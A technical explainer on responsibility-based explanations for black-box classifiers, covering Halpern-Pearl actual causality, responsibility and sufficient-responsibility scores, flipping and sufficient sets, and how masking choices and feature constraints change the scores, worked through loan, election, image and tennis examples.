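# Responsibility-based explanations for black-box classifiers

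## What a responsibility score says about a single decision

A bank may leave the first decision on a loan application to a classifier, a program that takes in a record of facts and returns one label from a fixed set, here "granted" or "refused". A refused applicant can reasonably ask which facts produced the refusal, and responsibility scores are one way to answer. They score each fact from 0 to 1, depending on how few other facts would have to change before changing this one turned the refusal into a grant. Anyone who can send records to the classifier and read the labels can in principle calculate the scores without seeing how the program works.

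Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning*, works through an invented case. John is an 18-year-old plumber with a basic education who lives in Harlem, has an income of 70K and owes 10K. The classifier refuses him a loan, but grants it if his age is changed to 25. It also grants the loan if his income is changed to 80K and his location to Brooklyn, though Bertossi assumes that neither change is enough alone. John's age therefore has responsibility 1. His income and location each have responsibility 1/2, because each has to change along with one other value to get him the loan.

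### Terms

A *feature* is one field of the record, such as age or income, and an *input* is a whole record, with one value for each feature. A *query* is one input sent to the classifier, together with the label it returns. A *black-box classifier* is one that an outsider can query but whose structure, weights and gradients are hidden. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) notes that a proprietary classifier may show users only its top label.

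Querying a classifier is enough to find causes of its labels, even without seeing how it works inside. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) illustrates this with a small decision tree that labels days as fit or unfit for tennis. Suppose a user who cannot see the tree enters a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind and gets "yes", then enters the same day with high humidity and gets "no". These two queries establish that the normal humidity was a *counterfactual cause* of the first label, meaning a feature value whose change alone changes the label.

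Often no single change moves the label. A *contingency set* for a feature is a set of other features that one changes first, without changing the label, so that changing the feature in question then does change it. The feature's *responsibility* is 1/(1+k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set, and 0 if it has none. In symbols, take a classifier C and an input e whose features have two possible values each, and write e[S] for the input that results from switching every feature in the set S. A set Γ that leaves out feature i is a contingency set for i when

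C(e[Γ]) = C(e)  and  C(e[Γ ∪ {i}]) ≠ C(e).

For a counterfactual cause, Γ is empty, so k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. The Resp score extends responsibility to features with more than two values, such as age, where one new value may get the loan approved and another may not. Another score, sufficient responsibility, is used to find features that are enough to keep the label.

If we change John's age to 25 and his name to Jack, he gets the loan. Under the first of the two conditions, the name gets no credit, because the new age alone switches the label. Without that condition, every feature on the record could get a score just by being changed along with the age.

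Responsibility scores give a *local explanation*, which covers a single input and its label, whereas a global explanation would describe how the classifier treats a whole class of inputs.

### Where the definition comes from

The idea is older than its use on classifiers. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) aims to define what it means for one particular event to have caused another. Many philosophers since Hume have answered with counterfactual dependence: C caused E if E would not have happened without C. This definition has a problem when two fires are advancing on a house. Fire A gets there first and burns the house down, but the definition doesn't count it as a cause, because fire B would have burned the house down anyway.

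Halpern and Pearl use structural causal models, which describe a situation with variables. Factors outside the model determine the values of the *exogenous* variables, which represent background conditions. Each of the remaining variables, called *endogenous*, has a *structural equation* that computes its value from the other variables. In their forest-fire example, F is 1 if there is a fire, L is 1 if lightning strikes, and ML is 1 if an arsonist lights a match. Given background conditions of dry wood and enough oxygen, the equation for F is F = L OR ML. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. If an intervention sets L to 0, F = L OR ML simplifies to F = ML.

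Suppose now that lightning struck and the arsonist lit the match. The fire does not depend on the match, since the lightning would have started it anyway. If an intervention sets L to 0, removing the lightning, the fire does depend on the match. Halpern and Pearl count the match as a cause because of this dependence under a contingency. Most of the difficulty in their full definition is specifying which contingencies are allowed. For example, the house would have depended on fire B if fire A had never started, but that contingency should not make fire B a cause, because fire B burned nothing.

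A verdict of this kind is all or nothing. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) makes it a matter of degree by counting the changes that the contingency requires. In its example, eleven voters decide an election by majority. At 6 to 5, each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1 for the victory, because one switched vote reverses it. At 8 to 3, two others on the winning side must switch before any one of its votes becomes decisive, so each winning voter has responsibility 1/3. At 11 to 0, five others must switch, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. Those who voted for the loser have responsibility 0, because switching their votes could only enlarge the victory. The score therefore falls as an outcome has more backup, and in a unanimous electorate of 1,001 each voter has responsibility 1/501.

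### A classifier as a causal model with two levels

The election is already a classifier, with eleven two-valued features and the winner as its label. *Explaining Image Classifiers*, by Chockler and Halpern, models classifiers in general the same way, following Mothilal and colleagues. The model has one variable for each feature and one for the output. Outside factors determine the features, and the features directly determine the output, so the causal network has depth 2. The features are assumed to be independent, meaning that setting one does not change the others, which Chockler and Halpern call a non-trivial assumption. The equation for the output is the classifier itself. In the model that Chockler and colleagues use for image classifiers, a single internal node represents the entire neural network, however many layers it has.

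Causal questions about the world are usually hard to answer because nobody can rerun the world with one thing changed. With a classifier, we can intervene by changing the input and reading the new label. We don't have to write down the structural equation, because the classifier evaluates it for us. The flat model also removes most of the complications in Halpern and Pearl's definition. Because there are no variables between the features and the output, their restriction on contingencies reduces to the condition given above, that the contingent changes leave the label unchanged.

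Something does get lost, as another of Chockler and Halpern's 2004 examples shows. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. A model that contains only the two throws and the bottle gives each throw responsibility 1/2. Adding variables for whose rock hits lowers Billy's responsibility to 0. Suzy's rises to 1, or stays at 1/2 if we rule out cases where Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses.

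The same thing can happen inside a classifier. Imagine a loan program that checks income first, refuses at once if it is too low, and reads the debt field only if the income passes. An applicant with a low income and a high debt fails at the first check. Income and debt still each score 1/2, because fixing either one changes the decision only if the other is fixed too. The program never read this applicant's debt, but the scores don't reflect that, since the definition uses only inputs and labels. Making the order of the checks count would require a different causal model, which would give a different score. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only within a particular model, and they think the choice of model is the right thing to argue about.

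### A worked example

Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, uses a circuit small enough to check by hand. It has four features, each 0 or 1, and after simplification it computes

output = x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)).

One can read it as a loan rule in which the bank lends (label 1) only to an existing customer (x1) who has either a guarantor (x2) or both a steady job (x3) and low debt (x4).

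Bertossi's input is (1, 0, 1, 0), a customer with a steady job, no guarantor and too much debt, which the classifier labels 0. Bertossi switches x2, which gives (1, 1, 1, 0) and changes the label to 1. Evaluating the formula on the other single changes shows that switching x4, which gives (1, 0, 1, 1), also changes the label to 1. Both x2 and x4 are therefore counterfactual causes and have a responsibility score of 1. Switching x1 to get (0, 0, 1, 0) or x3 to get (1, 0, 0, 0) leaves the label at 0.

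Neither x1 nor x3 has a contingency set, so both score 0. Every input with x1 = 0 gets label 0, so switching x1 from 1 to 0 can never produce label 1. After x3 switches from 1 to 0, the label is 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1, but then the label was already 1 before the switch, which breaks the condition on contingency sets. For example, changing x2 and then x3 leads to (1, 1, 0, 0), which has label 1, but so does the intermediate input (1, 1, 1, 0).

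The same applicant without an existing account is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the label is again 0. This time none of the four single changes alters the label, but two changes together can. The table gives the altered inputs behind each score.

| Input | Feature | Changed first | Then the feature itself | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), label 0 | x1 | no set works | – | 0 |
| | x2 | nothing | (1, 1, 1, 0), label 1 | 1 |
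| | x3 | no set works | – | 0 |
| | x4 | nothing | (1, 0, 1, 1), label 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), label 0 | x1 | x2: (0, 1, 1, 0), label 0 | (1, 1, 1, 0), label 1 | 1/2 |
| | x2 | x1: (1, 0, 1, 0), label 0 | (1, 1, 1, 0), label 1 | 1/2 |
| | x3 | no set works | – | 0 |
| | x4 | x1: (1, 0, 1, 0), label 0 | (1, 0, 1, 1), label 1 | 1/2 |

For x1 in the second input, either x2 or x4 can serve as the contingency set. The score depends only on the size of the smallest set, so having two of that size doesn't change it.

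The two inputs differ only in x1, but three of the four scores differ. Although the rule is the same and the applicant lacks a guarantor in both cases, the score for the missing guarantor drops from 1 to 1/2 because adding a guarantor would not be enough to change the decision in the second case.

### What the number does not measure

A responsibility score reflects how many other features must change before the feature in question can affect the decision. The possible values are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 1/3 means that two other features must change first. The calculation doesn't use the likelihood of any input, so a responsibility of 1/2 is not a probability. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which does use probability. It is roughly the responsibility an agent should have expected given what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a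 prisoner, one rifle holds live bullets, and none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Neither measure amounts to moral responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern note also seems to involve the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to the agent.

The scores are also not shares of a whole, because they need not add up to 1. They add up to 2 for the first input in the table and to 3/2 for the second. In the election, they add up to 6 when the vote is 6 to 5 and to 11/6 when it is 11 to 0. Telling the second applicant that the lack of a guarantor accounts for half of the refusal would be wrong, since two other features also score 1/2.

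Reading a score of 0 as a sign that the classifier ignores a feature is a worse mistake. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), x1 scores 0, yet it has more power over this classifier than any other feature, because x1 = 0 forces label 0 on all eight inputs that contain it. The score is 0 only because this applicant already had the favourable value; being a customer did not get anyone refused. A bank could not use that zero to argue that its classifier ignores whether people are customers. Bertossi says explicitly that responsibility, as defined here, does not explain a classifier's behaviour globally, and one applicant's scores are poor evidence about how the classifier treats another.

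Finally, the score identifies causes of the label. Chockler and colleagues write that an image classifier classifies data and not what the image represents, and the same is true of a classifier for loan records. John's age scored 1 because a record with 25 in the age field received the other label. That does not mean John will get the loan if he waits seven years, since his income, debts and address will probably have changed by then too. The score also doesn't explain how he came to owe 10K. An altered record can still be useful as advice. Bertossi mentions an applicant who learns that holding fewer credit cards might lead to approval. An applicant can act on that, but not on learning that a lower age would have helped. The responsibility score doesn't distinguish between these changes, since the number of cards and the age both score 1 if either change alone would switch the label.

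## Asking what would change the label or what is enough to keep it

John's responsibility scores depend on which small changes to the record he submitted turn the refusal into a grant. A set of features is a *flipping set* if changing them together changes the label, and it is *minimal* if no proper subset of it is also a flipping set.

One can also start by replacing every feature's value with a *masking value*, such as black for a pixel, and then restore original values until the original label returns. The restored features form a *sufficient set*, meaning that they keep the label while the rest stay masked. The set is minimal if no proper subset does the same. A feature's *sufficient responsibility* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no such set exists. Chockler and colleagues use this score for images. They show that if the fully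 masked image gets a different label from the original, the score is a degree of responsibility, computed by starting from the masked image and counting each restored pixel as a change.

In the eleven-voter election, six is the fewest votes that secure a majority however the other five people vote. Each winning voter therefore has sufficient responsibility 1/6, whether the result is 6 to 5, 8 to 3 or 11 to 0, whereas the change-based scores fell from 1 to 1/6 as the majority grew. Sufficient responsibility falls only when more features are needed together to secure the outcome.

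### Which question suits whom

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) separates the questions "Why did I get the loan?" and "Why didn't I get the loan?". A refused applicant is asking the second, and the useful answer is a small flipping set, because it lists what would have had to be different. A sufficient set has some use too. If the lack of an account is enough for a refusal, the applicant learns that finding a guarantor will not help until they have an account, but not whether opening one would get the loan.

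A radiologist whose software reports a tumour wants to know which part of the scan the classifier relied on, so that she can check whether it is tissue or an artefact. Suppose the scan shows two tumours and either one is enough for the label. Masking one doesn't change the label, so each has a change-based score of 1/2, and with more tumours the scores would be lower. If each tumour counts as one region, its sufficient responsibility is 1. The second score is better for her purpose, because the presence of other tumours doesn't make each one weaker evidence.

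Sufficiency under a mask doesn't always identify relevant pixels, though. If the classifier also labels a blank scan "no tumour", no pixels are needed to keep that label, so the only minimal sufficient set is empty and every pixel scores 0.

### One masking value or every value

A set of features can be enough to keep the label when the other features take one particular masking value, or whatever values they take. The second requirement is much stronger.

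In the worked example, the loan rule is output = x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)), and the second applicant, (0, 0, 1, 0), has label 0. If each feature's masking value is the opposite of the applicant's value, the fully masked record is (1, 1, 0, 1), which has label 1. Restoring x1 alone gives (0, 1, 0, 1), and restoring x2 alone gives (1, 0, 0, 1). Both records have label 0. Under this mask, {x1} and {x2} are the minimal sufficient sets.

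But x2 = 0 does not guarantee a refusal, because the record (1, 0, 1, 1) also has no guarantor and its label is 1. This did not show under the mask because the mask took away the applicant's job. To guarantee the refusal without relying on x1, we must hold both x2 and x4 at 0. The minimal sets that are sufficient for any values of the other features are therefore {x1} and {x2, x4}.

| Feature | Change-based responsibility | Sufficient responsibility, any other values | Sufficient responsibility, mask (1, 1, 0, 1) |
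|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A bank that tells an applicant "without an account we always refuse" is making the stronger claim and should check it against all values of the other features. For images, Chockler and colleagues choose the weaker claim. They argue that requiring sufficiency regardless of the other pixels gives much less intuitive results, and cite the output of Anchors, an earlier explanation tool, as evidence. This is plausible because the rest of a photograph could show anything, including a bigger picture of something else. A set of pixels that guarantees the label "cat" whatever the other pixels show might have to cover most of the image.

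A middle course is to define sufficiency over a chosen collection of maskings, as Kelly and Chockler (2025) do in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A set of pixels must then keep the label under every masking in the collection, one of which could, for example, put a different photograph in the background.

### How flipping sets and sufficient sets are linked

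When "sufficient" means sufficient whatever values the other features take, either kind of set determines the other. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa. (They call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation and a minimal flipping set a contrastive explanation; other authors call the former a prime-implicant explanation or a sufficient reason.)

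The theorem follows from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but for two-valued features the argument is short. Suppose a sufficient set S and a flipping set F had no feature in common. Changing F would leave S unchanged, so the label would have to both stay the same and change, which is impossible. Every sufficient set therefore hits every flipping set, meaning that the two share at least one feature. Conversely, if S hits every minimal flipping set, the features outside S contain no flipping set, so no change outside S can alter the label and S is sufficient. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that hit every minimal flipping set. A similar argument shows that the minimal flipping sets are the minimal sets that hit every minimal sufficient set.

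For the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0), the minimal flipping sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x4}. The minimal sets that hit both are {x1} and {x2, x4}, which are the two minimal sufficient sets found above. Conversely, a minimal set that hits both {x1} and {x2, x4} contains x1 and either x2 or x4, which gives the two flipping sets again.

The two lists always involve the same features, here everything except x3. The scores differ because the sizes of the sets differ. For example, x1 can change the label only together with another feature, but is enough by itself to keep it. Given the complete list of minimal flipping sets, one can calculate the minimal sufficient sets without querying the classifier again. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes this duality as instrumental in enumerating both kinds of explanation.

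### Where the link breaks

With only one masking value, the link can fail, as in the last column of the table, where {x2} is sufficient under that mask but shares no element with the flipping set {x1, x4}.

The following example, which is not taken from the literature, shows the largest possible gap between change-based responsibility and sufficient responsibility. An image has three regions a, b and c, and the classifier gives it the original label only when the visible regions are {a}, {a, c} or {a, b, c}. Masking c in the full image leaves {a, b} and changes the label, so c is a counterfactual cause with change-based responsibility 1. If the image is fully masked, revealing a alone restores the label, and no set without a does. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {a}, so c has sufficient responsibility 0.

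Both scores are correct. Region c matters only when b is visible, because showing b next to a changes the label and showing c as well restores it. When b and c are both masked, a keeps the label without c. If we instead require a sufficient set to keep the label no matter which other regions are visible, {a} is no longer sufficient, because {a, b} loses the label. The minimal sufficient set becomes {a, c}, which hits both minimal flipping sets, {a} and {c}. The duality then holds again, and c scores 1/2.

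Kelly and Chockler found the same behaviour in ResNet50, a standard image classifier. A small patch of a photograph was enough for the label "ladybug" with everything else masked. Restoring no more than 20 further pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the whole photograph is labelled "ladybug". They note that in such a case a sufficient set and a set whose masking loses the label need not overlap, just as {a} and {c} do not. One of their lemmas, however, has the inclusion the wrong way round. It puts each set that is sufficient under many maskings inside some set that is sufficient under full masking alone. In the three-region example, the first kind of set is {a, c} and the second is {a}, so the first contains the second.

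### Three versions of actual cause

Anyone who asks what would change the label must also choose a version of that question. Chockler and Halpern based responsibility on Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition of cause, and the two conditions on contingency sets given earlier follow that version. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005. For a classifier with two-valued features, the tighter version requires that every subset of the contingency set, not just the whole set, leave the label unchanged.

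*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) changed the definition again, so that a contingency may only hold variables at their actual values. In the flat model of a classifier, holding other features at their actual values has no effect, since changing one feature never changes another. A cause is therefore a minimal flipping set. Each feature in the set is part of a cause, and its responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal flipping set that contains it. In the 11 to 0 election, any six votes together are a cause, and each voter still has responsibility 1/6.

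The versions do not always agree. In another example constructed for illustration, a classifier has three two-valued features, a, b and c, and only changing a alone or all three together changes the label. Under the original definition, {a, c} is a contingency set for b because changing a and c together keeps the label, and changing b as well then changes it. No smaller set works, so b scores 1/3. Under the 2015 definition, b scores 0 because {a, b, c}, the only label-changing set with b in it, also contains {a} and so is not minimal. The 2005 version also gives 0, because a, which is in the contingency set, changes the label by itself.

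This can happen in the loan rule as well. The applicant (0, 0, 1, 1) has a steady job and low debt but neither an account nor a guarantor. Opening an account would be enough to get the loan. The missing guarantor still scores 1/3 under the original definition, because if the applicant opened an account and lost his job, a guarantor would decide whether he got the loan. The other two versions give it 0. For advice to this applicant, 0 is surely the better answer, since a scenario in which he loses his job has little to do with why the bank refused him.

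Halpern proves that all three versions agree on counterfactual causes, so a score of 1 does not depend on the version used. He also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones, so for a classifier with two-valued features, the original score is never lower than the 2015 score. The doubtful cases are therefore features with small positive scores under the original definition. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is right. The practical remedy is to state which version produced the scores.

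The versions agree completely if the classifier is *monotone*, meaning that every set containing a flipping set is also a flipping set. Let Γ be a smallest contingency set for feature i under the original definition. Changing Γ does not change the label, so changing any subset of Γ does not either. If changing i and only part of Γ changed the label, that part would be a smaller contingency set for i, but Γ is already a smallest one. So Γ together with i is a minimal flipping set, and the two scores are equal. Bertossi states a matching result for diagnosing faulty circuits, using models in which every set of suspects that contains a diagnosis is also a diagnosis.

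This condition is stronger than ordinary monotonicity, which requires only that raising a feature's value never lowers the output. The loan rule is monotone in the ordinary sense, but the versions gave different results for the guarantor because losing a job can undo the benefit of opening an account. When masking is the only change allowed, the stronger condition means that revealing more of the input never loses the label. The condition also restores the duality under a single masking value. The ladybug photograph shows that image classifiers can violate it.

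### Explanations as sets of features

People often want one set of features to look at rather than a score for each. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern define an explanation relative to a collection of contexts, which for a classifier are the inputs under consideration. A set of feature values explains a label if putting those values into any input in the collection produces the label, and if no proper subset has this property. At least one input in the collection must have both the values and the label. A necessity clause also requires that, in every input that has both, at least one of the values is part of an actual cause of the label, possibly together with values outside the set.

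Suppose three people can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. A's vote alone explains a win. If C also voted, A's vote is only part of a cause under the 2015 definition, because both votes would have to change to change the result. Mothilal and colleagues instead required the explanation to contain a cause in every context, which leaves only the three votes together as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern find this unreasonable. They prove that their own necessity clause follows automatically when the features are independent, some input gets another label, and the explanation must hold for all possible inputs. One then has to check only sufficiency and minimality.

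Few patches of an image would produce the label "cat" when pasted into every possible picture, so a partial explanation with goodness (α, β) relaxes that requirement. Given probabilities for the contexts, α is a lower bound on the probability that the necessity clause holds among inputs that already have the values and the label, and β is a lower bound on the probability that putting in the values produces the label. A small picture of a cat's head may have a very low β because pasting it into another image rarely changes that image's label to "cat".

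Partial explanations can handle "no tumour", but the probabilities and thresholds need to be chosen carefully. Tumours are rare, so in a general population almost any single pixel leaves the label at "no tumour" and can score well on both α and β. Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation must then include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. They also suggest using a net of pixels, none of which could belong to a tumour, spaced more closely than the width of the smallest tumour. They had not implemented an algorithm for this, and they regarded computing such explanations as difficult and specific to each field.

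Kelly and Chockler divide the task differently and define three kinds of explanation for an image:

- A *sufficient* explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is masked.
- A *necessary* explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking loses the label when everything else stays visible. It is a minimal flipping set in which the only allowed change is masking.
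- A *complete* explanation does both jobs, and no proper subset of it does both.

On the scan with two tumours, either tumour is a sufficient explanation, while the necessary and complete explanations each consist of both. A radiologist who wants to see all the evidence should therefore ask for a complete explanation. In other cases, however, a complete explanation can omit a region that affects the label. In the three-region example, {a} is a complete explanation because a alone is enough to keep the label and masking it changes the label. Masking c also changes the label, but no complete explanation includes c.

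All of these definitions use only the label, but an image classifier usually computes a confidence as well. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 labels a photograph "washbasin" with confidence 0.6, and the sufficient explanation gets the same label with confidence 0.04. To exclude such low-confidence explanations, they set a threshold and call an explanation *δ-confident* if the classifier's confidence is at least δ times its confidence in the original image. Their definition of a δ-confident complete explanation applies the threshold both when only the explanation is visible and when only the explanation is masked, but their published algorithm checks it only in the first case.

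Adding pixels can lower the classifier's confidence. The complete explanation of the washbasin gets a confidence of 0.757, higher than the full photograph, and masking it changes the label to "toilet seat". A *1-complete* explanation must match the original confidence exactly, or to four decimal places in Kelly and Chockler's implementation. For the washbasin, this meant adding pixels that lower the confidence, which they call *adjustment* pixels, until the set covered 82% of the image. Users cannot check any of these confidence conditions on a black-box classifier that returns only its top label.

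## What must be supplied besides the classifier's answers

Computing responsibility scores requires no access to the classifier beyond queries. But two people who query the same classifier about the same applicant can get different scores, because each must also decide which features may change, which combinations of values to allow, and what to put in place of a hidden feature.

### Access to the classifier

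Chockler and colleagues built ReX to approximate sufficient responsibility for images. In ReX's *Background information*, they write that they assume they can modify inputs, send them to the classifier and observe the output. A refused loan applicant usually cannot do that, because she can submit her own record only once, and inventing an income on a real application could be fraud. One query cannot identify a cause, so she needs the bank, or an auditor with access from the bank, to run altered records through the classifier for her.

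The answers also have to be stable, since the definition of responsibility assumes that the same input always gets the same label. ReX's *Configuration* warns that a set of pixels can keep the label when the classifier processes 64 images at a time and lose it when the classifier processes one at a time. Small sets of pixels often get the label with very low confidence, so rounding in the arithmetic can be enough to change it. If a borderline input changes its label between runs, a feature's score can change from 1 to 1/2. Analysts should repeat the queries that decide a score and run them all on one version of the model.

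The number of queries limits what an analyst can conclude. An input with four two-valued features has 15 altered versions, and one with twenty has more than a million. In the worked example, four queries are enough to test every change to a single feature of the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0), and none of these changes alters the label. The analyst then knows only that no feature scores above 1/2. An analyst who stopped there and reported a score of zero for every feature would be wrong about three of the four. Users of ReX can limit the number of combinations it tries, but the limit applies to each iteration, and ReX runs 20 iterations by default.

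Responsibility is calculated only from labels, but some two-label classifiers return a single number, so the analyst must choose the threshold that turns it into a label. Suppose a bank refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default is 0.5 or more, and changing a refused applicant's income lowers her risk to 0.45. Her income is a counterfactual cause of the refusal. An analyst who wrongly set the threshold at 0.4 would count the altered record as another refusal and miss this cause.

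Confidence also allows a stricter test of whether an altered image has kept its label. ReX can discard an altered image if the classifier's confidence in the label falls below a set fraction of its confidence for the original image, as in Kelly and Chockler's δ-confident explanations. By default, ReX does not discard images or weight scores by confidence, so the classifier only needs to supply its top label.

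Some explanation methods, such as LIME and RISE, work on a black-box classifier. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the input, and RISE hides random parts of an image and averages the results. Other methods need the *gradient*, which measures how fast an output changes as each input value changes slightly. Chockler and colleagues call these methods grey-box if they need only discretionary information of this kind from inside the network. One example is integrated gradients, which follows the gradient while the image gradually replaces a blank baseline. White-box methods can also use the network's layers. Grad-CAM uses the final convolutional layer, and layer-wise relevance propagation works back through all the layers.

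SHAP methods, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, fall into more than one of these groups. KernelSHAP only queries the classifier, whereas GradientSHAP needs gradients. A reader therefore has to know which version of SHAP produced an explanation to know what it required.

### Which features may change

Bertossi lets the analyst declare some features exogenous, which here means fixed at their actual values. A fixed feature cannot be a cause or belong to a contingency set. One reason to fix a feature is that its value could not be different, but Bertossi lets the choice depend on the application.

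The choice can remove an explanation altogether. The loan rule was output = x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)), and the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0) had no account, no guarantor, a steady job and too much debt. Her change-based scores depend on which feature the analyst fixes:

| Fixed feature | x1 (account) | x2 (guarantor) | x3 (job) | x4 (low debt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x1 | fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
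| x2 | 1/2 | fixed | 0 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | fixed | 1/2 |
| x4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | fixed |

With x1 fixed at 0, the formula gives 0 whatever the other features are, so no feature has a positive score. A bank that treated customer status as fixed would have no explanation to give her, although opening an account may be the easiest change she could make.

Fixing x2 and x4 together has the same effect. The sets {x1} and {x2, x4} are her minimal sufficient sets when the other features can take any values. Once every feature in either set is fixed, changing the others cannot alter the label.

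Fixing a feature never raises another feature's change-based score, because it removes contingency sets and adds none, but it can raise another feature's sufficient responsibility. With x2 fixed at 0, the applicant needs x1, x3 and x4 all to be 1, so x4 = 0 is enough by itself for a refusal, and its sufficient responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1.

Which features to hold fixed depends on the purpose of the explanation. John cannot make himself 25, so an adviser might hold his age fixed. His income and location keep their scores of 1/2, and he learns that a higher income and a move to Brooklyn would together get him the loan. *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) calls such altered records actionable, because they may lead to changes a person can really make. An auditor looking for age discrimination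 should leave age free to vary, since it is the only feature that changed John's label by itself.

Engineers diagnosing a fault must also choose what may vary. In one of Bertossi's circuits, an AND gate takes inputs a and b, and an OR gate takes the AND gate's output and c. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the output should be 1, but it is 0. Bertossi uses a classifier that checks whether these readings are consistent with a given list of faulty gates. He fixes the readings and lets only the gates' status vary. The OR gate then has responsibility 1 for the inconsistency and the AND gate has 0. If he had let c vary as well, c would also have scored 1, because 0 is the correct output when c = 0, but that score doesn't help anyone find the broken gate.

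The analyst also has to list the alternative values for any feature with more than two values. Bertossi and Reyes assume a finite list for each feature. If the list of ages stopped at 21 and the classifier refused John at every age on it, his age would no longer score 1. The Resp score also needs a population distribution to weight the alternatives.

### Whether features vary independently

Changing one feature and leaving the others alone makes sense only if the features can vary independently. Chockler and colleagues argue that pixels can, because covering one pixel does not change the value of any other, however strongly the two are correlated. The same is true when a real object stands in front of the subject of a photograph. They made one of their test sets by placing patches over ordinary photographs, and they regard each result as a valid image.

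Chockler and Halpern write that the independence assumption is generally untrue in practice. If one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, for example, they expect a group below it to show an eye. They adopt the assumption anyway because it makes explanations much easier to extract.

The disagreement is largely about what a pixel variable represents. Chockler and Halpern imagine a display with two pixels, A and B, in which lighting A switches B off even if B has power. The classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is lit. Suppose both have power, so A is lit and B is dark. Painting A black in the image file changes the label, which makes A a counterfactual cause. Cutting the power to A on the display lets B light up, so the label stays the same. An ordinary classifier receives the file, so treating pixels as independent seems right when the aim is to explain its label. Chockler and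 colleagues make an exception for models that are said to learn causes, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name and then derive the label from them.

The argument about pixels also applies to records, since changing the age on a form does not change the years of employment. But records are harder than images because changing one field can produce an impossible record, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of employment, whereas a photograph with a patch over it is still a possible photograph.

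Suppose a classifier refuses everyone under 21 and lends to everyone else. A 40-year-old with 20 years of employment gets a loan, and her age scores 1 because changing it to 18 leads to a refusal. Suppose the analyst then allows only records in which employment began at age 16 or later. Her age cannot fall below 21 unless her years of employment first fall to 4 or fewer, so her age scores 1/2. The classifier is the same in both cases. The score of 1 better describes the classifier's rule, which uses only age, while the score of 1/2 also reflects which applicants could exist.

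A written rule like this one handles impossible records sensibly, but a classifier that learned from data may not, because its training data contained none. Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, criticise methods that assume features are independent, because they probe classifiers with values that may rarely occur in the original data. They add causal relationships between features to LIME and report that this version reproduces the classifier's behaviour more faithfully than the original LIME.

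The usual defence is that nobody knows the true relationships between features. For this reason, *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) treats every correlation between features as the effect of unknown outside factors, accepting some loss of generality. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) adds that a causal model linking a patient's age, body mass index and number of pregnancies would be very hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. Such a model might also be irrelevant if the patient only wants to check her data for mistakes, because an error in one field can occur without an error in another. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what else it would change.

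### Using constraints to exclude impossible inputs

An analyst who cannot build a causal model may still know that some combinations of feature values never occur. Bertossi and Reyes write their search for altered inputs as a logic program, so the analyst can exclude a combination by adding one line. Their example is a naive Bayes classifier that decides whether a day is fit for tennis from outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (high, medium or low), humidity (high or normal) and wind (strong or weak). For each label, the classifier multiplies the label's frequency in the training data by the frequency of each feature value among examples with that label, then picks the label with the larger product. For a rainy day with high temperature, normal humidity and weak wind, the products are 4/189 for "yes" and 4/875 for "no", so the label is "yes".

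Bertossi and Reyes suppose that in one region a high temperature never occurs with a strong wind, and that in another the temperature determines the humidity. In the second region a high temperature always comes with normal humidity, and a medium or low temperature with high humidity. Applying the definition of responsibility to their published probabilities gives these scores:

| Feature | Every combination allowed | No high temperature with strong wind | Temperature determines humidity |
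|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Humidity | 1 | 1 | not changed separately |
| Wind | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

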